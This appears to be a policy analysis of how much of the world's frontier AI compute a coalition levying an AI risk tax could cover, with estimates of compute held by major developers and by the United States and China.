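# How Much of the World's Frontier AI Compute Could a Taxing Coalition Cover?

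## Why a tax on AI risk depends on how much compute it covers

An AI risk tax is a charge on developing or running advanced artificial intelligence, meant to make firms bear the expected harm they impose on other people. No government appears to levy one, but legislators, economists and AI executives argued over taxes on AI for much of 2026. Opponents repeatedly objected that if one country taxes the work, the work will go on in another. The strength of this objection depends largely on the tax's *coverage*, the share of the world's relevant computing capacity to which the tax applies. A *taxing coalition*, a group of countries that levy the same or similar AI risk taxes, can cover more of that capacity than a single country can.

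### Pricing a harm to other people

A corrective tax puts a price on a harm that the market leaves out. The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about industrial smoke in 1920. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' dirty air, so the factory produces more smoke than it would if the owner paid for all three. Economists call this uncompensated harm a negative externality. The standard remedy is to tax the activity at its marginal external cost, the harm that one more unit does to everyone else.

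The harm at issue is a catastrophe in which humans lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to build a biological weapon. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) call this risk an externality of AI because frontier firms collect the gains while society at large and later generations bear the risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the problem with two rival firms. Each advance in the technology raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop, but only if the other stops too. The firms consider only their own losses, so a tax would have to make them account for losses to the rest of the world.

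Suppose, for illustration, that a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. A developer who expects to earn $600 million from the model would go ahead if the risk were untaxed, but would drop the run if the tax equaled the expected harm. The developer could instead spend $50 million on safeguards that halve the risk, which would lower the tax to $500 million and leave a $50 million profit.

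Nobody can set the real rate that precisely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an eighteen-month, full-speed sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgment rather than a measurement. Other people's guesses are far lower. A tax set well below the true harm would still give firms some incentive to reduce risk, but any tax big enough to change what firms do at home is also big enough to make an untaxed country attractive.

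### Why compute is a candidate for the tax base

A tax needs a base, a quantity that officials can measure and multiply by a rate. AI risk makes a poor base because officials have no way to measure it, but compute is a plausible stand-in. *AI compute* means the computing capacity of specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Companies install these chips in very large numbers in data centres, which supply them with power and cooling.

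The chips are used mainly for training and inference. *Training* means running a model over enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. *Inference* means running the finished model for users, for example to answer a question or write a program. Developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better models. *Frontier AI compute* is the AI compute that developers of the most capable models use for all of this, and *frontier training capacity* is the part of it that can go to research and training rather than serving users.

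The tax should cover training, but whether it should also cover inference depends on where the risk comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the risk comes from developing the technology. A firm that stops advancing adds no further risk even if it keeps selling what it has built, so inference should go untaxed. Gan allows for risk both from each step to a stronger model and from every month that a model of a given strength is running, in which case inference should be taxed too.

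Compute is also hard to hide and, for now, hard to do without. Citing earlier governance research, Gan says that outsiders can detect and monitor it and can distinguish training from inference. Models grow more powerful as developers train them with more data, parameters and computation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The amount of computation per notable model has risen faster than its unit cost has fallen, so training has become much more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that training now costs more than academic and open-source groups can afford, and estimates that the cluster of chips for a frontier run typically costs around ten times as much as the run itself. A tax on frontier training would therefore have few taxpayers, all of them large.

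The expense also explains who owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as *hyperscalers*, own the largest fleets of data centres. Google trains its Gemini models on its own hardware, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs, often from hyperscalers. One training run can therefore involve a developer in San Francisco, a cloud provider in Seattle and a data centre in the Gulf. Whether the coalition covers that run depends on whether its law applies the tax to the developer, the cloud provider or the data centre.

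Compute is only a proxy for risk. A flat charge per unit of compute would reward the developer in the example above for a smaller run but not for halving the risk. Legislators could partly fix this with the kind of credit that Faivre and Cen mention, for firms that meet safety benchmarks, but somebody would then still have to judge safety. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht accepts the corrective rule but raises a more basic objection. If building and using chips teaches the industry to make them cheaper, compute also benefits outsiders, and the right policy might be a subsidy. This is a good argument against taxing all compute alike. It is weaker against a charge on frontier training alone, where the danger is concentrated, but some of the learning there also spills over to others, so whether a tax or a subsidy is best depends on how large one thinks the risk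 is.

### What lawmakers have proposed so far

Hardly anyone in politics has proposed the tax just described. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 deal mostly with lost jobs, electricity and the distribution of AI wealth. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, along with general reforms such as a wealth tax. None of the 34 has catastrophic risk as its stated target.

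As of mid-May 2026, nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in the US Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the first in June. It would impose a one-time tax that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay in their own stock, giving the government half of each company. In August, Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which would tax tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that a language model reads and writes. Companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, and the rate would rise with unemployment, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office.

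Other members of Congress proposed taxing data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres of more than one megawatt, and Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes both. By late October, Wyden was promoting bills that included a data-centre excise tax (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*).

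Senator Mark Kelly's September bill comes closest to a compute tax in its wording. It would tax digital advertising, the "excess profits" of AI firms and AI usage, with the last based on generated data, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The tax columnist Leahey (2026) noticed that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. If that means data the model generates, a ten-megabyte video clip would count for a thousand times as much as an essay of about 1,700 words, and a months-long training run might produce hardly anything taxable.

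Two technology executives have discussed taxing AI for redistribution. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent federal tax on revenue from model usage, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would pay 10 percent on its tokens.

Most of these levies fall on the sale or use of AI, which is a deliberate choice when the goal is revenue. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, distinguish taxes on final services from taxes on productive investment. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, recommends charging at inference because this avoids distorting AI development. The tax would also be collected where customers use the tokens, so moving the servers would not reduce it. A risk tax is meant to distort development, but it loses this protection against relocation when it is applied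 to training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) does list a direct corrective tax on the number of computing operations each company uses, but its purpose is to encourage efficiency.

All the federal bills were still proposals in autumn 2026. The closest to an enacted tax is in Virginia, where lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. In Europe, the parliamentarian Pasquale Tridico called in 2024 for taxing AI across the continent but admitted that he did not know how.

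### Coverage and leakage

Relocation matters less for some of these taxes than for others. If a levy on cooling water drives a data centre two states away, the old neighbours get their water back, so the levy has partly achieved its purpose. Relocation does little to reduce catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model is about as dangerous to people in Virginia whether its developer trains it there or in Brazil.

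The *leakage rate* measures how much of the taxed activity reappears elsewhere. It is the increase in the activity outside the coalition divided by the reduction inside:

leakage rate = increase outside ÷ reduction inside

Suppose the world uses 1,000 units of training compute and the coalition taxes 800 of them, so coverage is 80 percent. Firms inside the coalition respond to the tax by cutting 100 units, and outsiders add 20. Leakage is 20 ÷ 100, or 20 percent, and the world total falls by 80 units, to 920. Coverage also falls, to about 76 percent, because the coalition now has 700 of those 920 units. If leakage were 100 percent, the world total would not change, and above that it would rise.

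Compute outside the coalition can grow in at least two ways. A taxed developer may move a planned run to a data centre outside the coalition. Untaxed rivals may also expand, either because the tax raises their competitors' costs or because chips become cheaper when taxed firms buy fewer of them. A law that taxes developers wherever they rent compute could prevent the first kind of growth but not the second.

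*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, argues that an American tax would not hinder AI development worldwide and would only send the investment elsewhere. Taken literally, this means a leakage rate of 100 percent. ITIF cites signs that firms are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, as well as the ambitions of the United Arab Emirates, but gives no estimate. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, whom Leddy quotes, say more cautiously that Wyden's plan to end a tax break for data centres "may" drive investment overseas. A compute tax would surely drive some investment abroad, but the amount depends partly on how much capacity already lies outside the tax. ITIF is also discussing a tax by the United States alone, which has the largest share of the world's AI compute, followed by China. A tax by a coalition would leave firms fewer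 places to go.

A low leakage rate may still not be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's technology determines the risk, however close its rival is. If AI risk works roughly this way, 20 extra units scattered among twenty small laboratories are nearly harmless, but the same 20 units could matter a great deal if one developer has them all and they are enough to build a frontier model.

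Anyone considering an AI risk tax therefore needs to know what share of the world's frontier AI compute a given coalition holds, whether that coalition is the United States alone, the United States with its allies, or a wider group that includes the Gulf states or China. They also need to know what share would be enough to keep leakage small and to stop countries outside the coalition from training the models that the tax has made expensive.

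## Choosing what to count as frontier training capacity

Coverage is a fraction, so an estimator has to decide what to count in it before calculating it. No company or government publishes a figure for the world's frontier training capacity, so the estimator has to derive computing capacity from the some figures companies publish for revenue, spending and electrical power. Choices that change a country's share of the world total matter much more for an AI risk tax than choices that change only the total. Nearly all the public estimates come from one research group, Epoch AI, so there is little to check them against.

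### Chips, power or money

The obvious thing to count is chips, but chips differ too much. In the last quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s, its standard AI chips at the time. It also sold about 325,000 H20s, a much weaker version for China that complied with American export controls. Figures from Epoch AI show how much the comparison depends on the measure:

| Measure | H20 | H100 and H200 | H20 relative to H100 and H200 |
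|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 325,000 | 681,000 | 48% |
| Rated power of the chips | 130 MW | 477 MW | 27% |
| Purchase cost | $3.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 23% |
| Peak 8-bit operations, in H100e | 49,000 | 681,000 | 7% |

An estimate of China's share that counted chips would give these H20s about seven times the weight that their computing speed justifies.

Power is a useful measure because developers sometimes disclose it, but newer chips do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, performs about 1.75 times as many operations per watt as the H100. A count in gigawatts therefore overstates the capacity of countries with old or inefficient chips. Comparing chip power in one country with data-centre power in another would also be misleading, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips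 once servers, networking and cooling are included.

Measuring capacity by spending would mislead in a different way, by badly understating the capacity of Google and Amazon, and so of the United States. Google designs its own chips and pays its supplier Broadcom about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which does nearly as many operations per second as an H100 costing around $25,000. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on the TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2025 bought 5.9 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s. The ratio was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 1.8 for the GB200.

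### The H100-equivalent

The usual answer is to count each chip by its speed. One *H100-equivalent* (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit precision because developers now use it widely for inference, and the major ones also use it for training. A different precision would usually change the ratios between chips little, because most chips slow down in proportion to the length of the numbers.

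H100e measures a chip by the arithmetic speed its manufacturer specifies, but chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and faster arithmetic does not shorten that wait. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. H100e therefore understates the share of inference capacity held by a country that buys the newest chips. The error is probably smaller for training, which relies more on raw arithmetic. Some error remains because developers also train models by having them generate large amounts of text and grading the results, which resembles inference.

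### Stock or flow, sold or running

An estimator can count the *stock* (all the compute installed at a given date) or the *flow* (the compute added during a period). The stock determines what a tax would cover on its first day, and the flow determines how that coverage changes. At present, a country's share of the stock moves quickly toward its share of the flow. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. A country that began such a year with 10 percent of the stock and received 30 percent of the new compute would end it with about 23 percent of the stock. Quarterly additions rose about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 they have grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI.

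The stock estimates start from sales. For Nvidia, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides the company's revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices for each type of chip. Nvidia's chief executive later disclosed sales, excluding China, of 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. The model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so it was about 15 percent low on Blackwells. The figures for Amazon are weaker because they rest largely on two data-centre campuses and a guess that these hold about half of all Trainium2 chips.

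Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, puts total sales across all chipmakers at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Not all of those chips were running, because chips must first be built into servers, shipped, installed and connected to power. If this takes one quarter, the running stock at the end of 2025 equalled the sales total three months earlier, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

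There is little evidence on the lag. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year. But overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Applying one average lag to every chip also tends to undercount the chips that are running, because when sales are growing fast, chips installed immediately make up a large share of them.

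A tax on training should count running chips, because chips that haven't been installed can't train models. The lag between buying and installing chips matters less for coverage than for the total. If every country takes equally long to install its chips, counting 12 million instead of 16 million doesn't change any country's share. The lag distorts coverage only when it differs between countries, for example when one country buys chips faster than its grid can connect them.

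These totals are already out of date. If cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025 and then grew 2.6-fold, they reached roughly 31 million by mid-2026. With the same lags, the running stock would be 20 to 25 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a tenth of what all makers had sold by the end of 2025.

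### How much of it is frontier compute

Most of this capacity does not belong in a count of frontier AI compute. The May estimate covers the five developers that probably have the most. It counts the compute they use rather than what they own, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. At the end of 2025, it estimates, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 to 0.7 million. Together these three used fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30 percent of the world's running compute.

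Frontier use is harder to estimate for Google and Meta. Together they owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and both companies use large models to choose what people see in their feeds and ads. If about half of their compute went to their frontier laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, that adds roughly 15 percent of the world total. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Other uses include smaller developers' language models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models for biology and robotics.

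In September, Epoch AI replaced the rough figures for the five developers with a model for each. The ranges below are 90 percent intervals, meaning that each has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, according to its model.

| Developer | May 2026 estimate for end of 2025 | September 2026 median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million H100e | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
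| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | roughly half of Meta's fleet | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6–0.7 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of a running stock of 16 million. With a two-quarter lag, the five have about 5.7 million of 12 million, or 47 percent, which is still slightly under half. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million would give just over half, but that would wrongly apply the longer lag to the total alone, since it also reduces the number of chips running at Google and Meta.

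The list is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers in principle but so far covers only American ones. The list also omits Microsoft and Amazon, which train large models of their own. If the five estimates are right, the true frontier share is therefore somewhat higher than 38 percent.

It has probably also risen since. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Their spending in 2026 fits continued fast growth. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, triple its 2025 figure, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter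 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's cloud bill for all of 2025 was $6.8 billion. Part of the increase came from renting a rival's existing capacity. In May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100e by mid-2026, because SpaceX was expanding a second site.

### How 1.9 gigawatts became 1.7 million H100e

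OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the larger ones because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into computing capacity.

The estimate depends on whether the 1.9 gigawatts cover only computing equipment, meaning servers and networking, or also cooling and other losses. In the second case, less power is left for chips and the estimate falls to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that the figure covers only computing equipment, partly because the industry usually quotes power that way.

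To estimate which chips the power runs, the model assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, a customer that added 100 megawatts would have 60 megawatts of the 1,500-watt chip and 40 of the 1,000-watt chip.

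The last step is to divide the total power by the power each chip needs. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so one megawatt runs 688 of them. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. A fleet with roughly three H100s or H200s for every two Blackwells, which is close to OpenAI's estimated mix, provides about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. The full model also includes some older chips and accounts for uncertainty about what the power figure covers, and its median is 1.74 million.

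A separate calculation, which divides OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 by rental prices after adjusting for growth during the year, gives 1.64 million. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is good evidence for the estimate.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a number OpenAI gave in a memo to its own investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The gap could be due to cheaper chips and a late burst of growth, or to an error in the memo.

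### Research, training and inference

Frontier developers also use much of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. A year earlier, research and development had the larger share. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI compiled, so about 60 percent of the total went to research and development.

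Less evidence is available for the other three. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its shared AI research costs together with some unrelated ones. Epoch AI tentatively infers from these that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for research and development, which would be a little over 60 percent of its median total. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 percent of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which would leave a tenth for every consumer product that uses AI.

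The split can also change quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026. In 2025, inference cost the company about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $9.8 billion in those six months, more than the entire compute and infrastructure expense. Inference must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, so the 2025 split is a poor guide to the 2026 one.

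Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. A tax on final runs alone would miss most frontier training capacity, and the share of final-run compute that a coalition covers could differ from its share of all frontier training capacity.

### From the world total to frontier training capacity

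The figures for the end of 2025 are complete enough for a worked estimate. Each row of the table multiplies the result of the row above.

| Step | Central value | Plausible range | High ÷ low | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold | 20 million | 17–23 million | 1.4 | 20 million |
| Share that is running | 80% | 60–90% | 1.5 | 16 million |
| Share that frontier developers use | 38% | 30–50% | 1.7 | 6.1 million |
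| Share for research and training | 55% | 40–70% | 1.75 | 3.4 million |

The ranges are partly judgment. The range for sales is 15 percent either way, which is about the width of Epoch AI's interval for Google's fleet and about the size of the Nvidia model's error on Blackwells. The range for the running share allows for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. The range for frontier use assumes that the errors for the five developers partly cancel. For the last row, OpenAI and Anthropic together devote about 1.6 million H100e to research and training, at 50 and 60 percent of their compute respectively. If the other three devote between 30 and 80 percent of their 3.2 million, the share for all five is between about 40 and 70 percent.

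The central estimate of frontier training capacity is 3.4 million H100e, or 17 percent of what the industry had sold. Using the low end of every step gives 1.2 million, and using the high end gives 7.2 million. If the errors are independent, a range of roughly 2 to 5 million is more reasonable.

The split between research and inference adds the most uncertainty, narrowly ahead of the frontier share. Both depend on how a few companies divide up chips they already have, which outsiders can barely observe. Counting the chips is easier. An estimator who needs only the amount can start with the 6.1 million from the developer models, which narrows the range to about 2.4 to 4.6 million. A tax authority could narrow the range much further by requiring a handful of companies to report how they use their compute.

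Frontier training could use more chips than it does now, however. A developer can move chips from inference to training if it is willing to serve fewer customers. It cannot do this with chips that a cloud company controls and uses to sell the developer's models, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI's, which is a reason to leave those chips out. Chips that now rank advertisements could also train language models if their owners chose. The 3.4 million is therefore the right base for estimating how much taxed activity there is today, but the whole stock is better for estimating what untaxed countries could do if they tried.

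Most estimates by country cover the whole stock of AI compute rather than frontier training alone. Epoch AI, for example, estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. All five developers in the worked estimate are American, so if a tax applied to developers wherever they rented chips, the United States would probably cover a larger share of frontier training than its share of the chips.

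## Estimating the American and Chinese shares

Epoch AI's customs-based shares, 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China, date from October 2026 and include the chips that China makes itself. Other estimates start from lists of known data centres, or divide chipmakers' sales among their customers. Customs records and data centre lists show where the chips are, while sales figures show who owns them. A tax could be based on either location or ownership.

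### Customs records and domestic production

Taiwanese plants package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most AI compute crosses a border before anyone uses it. A country's compute can therefore be estimated by adding up its imports, converting their value into chips and then into H100e, and adding domestic production. The American share of 72 percent and the Chinese share of 10 percent, both summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, come from this method.

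The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) wrote in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that, according to Epoch AI, the United States received 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026 and China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. Both figures need checking, because Epoch AI's own summary contains neither and the article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington.

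The American figure is consistent with the others. If the industry had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and 31 million by mid-2026, then an American share of 78 percent of the 11 million added and 72 percent of the total implies a share of about 69 percent at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure also fits, since with 18 percent of the chips but 10 percent of the compute, China would have chips about half as fast, on average, as those elsewhere. Nvidia's H20 has only 15 percent of an H100's speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts Huawei's Ascend 910B at about a third of an H100's speed and the 910C at about three-quarters. Both figures are therefore plausible, but an estimate of coverage is safer with the 72 and 10 percent that Epoch AI published itself.

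The main weakness of the method is that customs codes don't match AI chips well. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), points out that American imports under the code for GPUs are far smaller than Nvidia's production would imply. This is probably because most GPUs are shipped inside servers or graphics cards. But the codes for servers and their parts also include machines that have nothing to do with AI. Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other across three relevant codes, but the United States put most of it under one code, while Taiwan recorded more under the other two. Adding the three codes together removes this discrepancy, but the total still includes ordinary servers.

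Some goods also pass through another country before they reach their final market. Mexico assembles servers for the American market, often from Taiwanese parts, so a count of Taiwan's exports by first destination would place some American compute in Mexico. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found in trade statistics that the server imports China attributes to Taiwan are worth 75 times the exports Taiwan reports sending to China. It helps explain this gap that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. An estimate based on Taiwan's records alone would badly undercount China's compute.

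### Lists of known clusters

An older method lists AI clusters (large groups of chips linked into one system) and adds up their performance by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used this method to estimate the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent in March 2025. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The paper describes the overall split as broadly representative, which is true only if the list missed about the same proportion everywhere. De Soyres and colleagues, who use data from the same project, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because little information about Chinese sites is public.

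Uneven coverage could change the result a lot. If the list included Chinese clusters half as often as all the others, China's 15 units would represent 30, the total would rise from 100 to 115, and the shares would become 26 percent for China and 65 percent for the United States. The customs estimate, however, puts China's share below 15 percent. China's share has fallen over time, which probably explains some of that difference, and some may come from American capacity that the list missed.

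These shares are out of date but are still cited as current. In February 2026, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, wrote that the United States "currently controls" about 75 percent of frontier AI compute. The cluster list recorded where clusters were located, not who controlled them or whether they were used for frontier AI. Customers in other countries can use many of them through the cloud.

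Examining sites one by one is still a good way to check large installations. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 123,000 H100e of compute, probably in Huawei chips. That is about 6 percent of China's total compute at the end of 2025, as estimated below. An analyst who missed a handful of such sites would greatly underestimate China's total.

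### Dividing sales among owners

Sales figures show who bought the chips. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia sells to many more companies, but it has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, a group that in some quarters included Meta. Epoch AI divides that revenue using analysts' estimates. For 2025 it gives Microsoft 21 percent, Meta about 13, Amazon and Google about 9 each, and Oracle 7 to 8. It then checks these shares against the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at 11 percent, but Epoch AI raised the figure because 11 percent would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending fell in 2025, during an AI boom.

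To estimate China's share, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under successive export rules. It then adds 10 to 20 percent of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first controls in October 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The cloud company CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e, xAI 550,000 and Tesla 120,000, for a total of roughly 1.5 million. Including these three American companies brings the American share by ownership to nearly 79 percent. The true share is higher because Epoch AI counts smaller American cloud companies in a leftover category that it cannot fully break down.

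American companies thus own more compute than is located in the United States. At least 7 percent of the world's compute must be American-owned chips in other countries, and the share is higher if foreign companies own some of the chips in the United States. A tax on owners would cover that compute, unlike a tax on data centres in the United States.

This method does not show where chips are, so it cannot by itself estimate shares for a tax based on location. It omits smuggled chips from the Chinese total and does not account for who rents which chips. The totals include chips that customers have bought but not yet installed, but exclude Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

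### Why 5 percent and 10 percent can both be right for China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, about half the customs figure. Adding two omitted groups of chips closes most of the gap. The table converts "just over 5 percent" to 1.1 million H100e.

| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | H100e | Running total | Share of world |
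|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made by Huawei | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| Smuggled (median estimate) | 0.66 million | 1.76 million | 8.8% |
| Made by smaller Chinese companies | 0.2 million | 1.96 million | 9.7% |

The world total of 20 million already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, so counting them as China's raises only China's total. Adding the chips from smaller Chinese companies raises both China's total and the world's. ChinaTalk counts about 204,000 H100e from nine of these companies, with about a third coming from Alibaba's chip unit.

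The number of smuggled chips is by far the least certain entry. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations allege nearly 300,000 in total. Epoch AI scaled this up to account for undetected cases and got a median of 530,000. A separate estimate of how many banned chips change hands inside China gave 700,000, and the published figure blends the two. The range is wide mainly because the detected share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. China's share of the world total would be about 8 percent at the low end of the interval and 14 percent at the high end.

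Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of hardware was diverted, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. At the same price, the gap would be about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of the median estimate. Because the gap covers only trade with Malaysia, it is consistent with the estimate but does not confirm it.

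The dates don't match either, since the 9.7 percent is for the end of 2025 and the customs data seem to run to mid-2026. To still have 10 percent of 31 million H100e by then, China would have needed to add about 1.1 million in six months, more than half of what it already had. That would be fast, given that official Nvidia exports to China paused in 2025 and sales of the licensed H200 had not begun by January 2026. Perhaps customs records include more smuggled chips than the median estimate does, or perhaps the true share in mid-2026 was 8 or 9 percent and was rounded up to "about 10."

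In April 2026, ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9 percent of the world total: 460,000 bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China. This count provides only limited support because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI. In the comments under the article, a reader cites a more independent figure from a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, or half as much if it refers to 8-bit operations.

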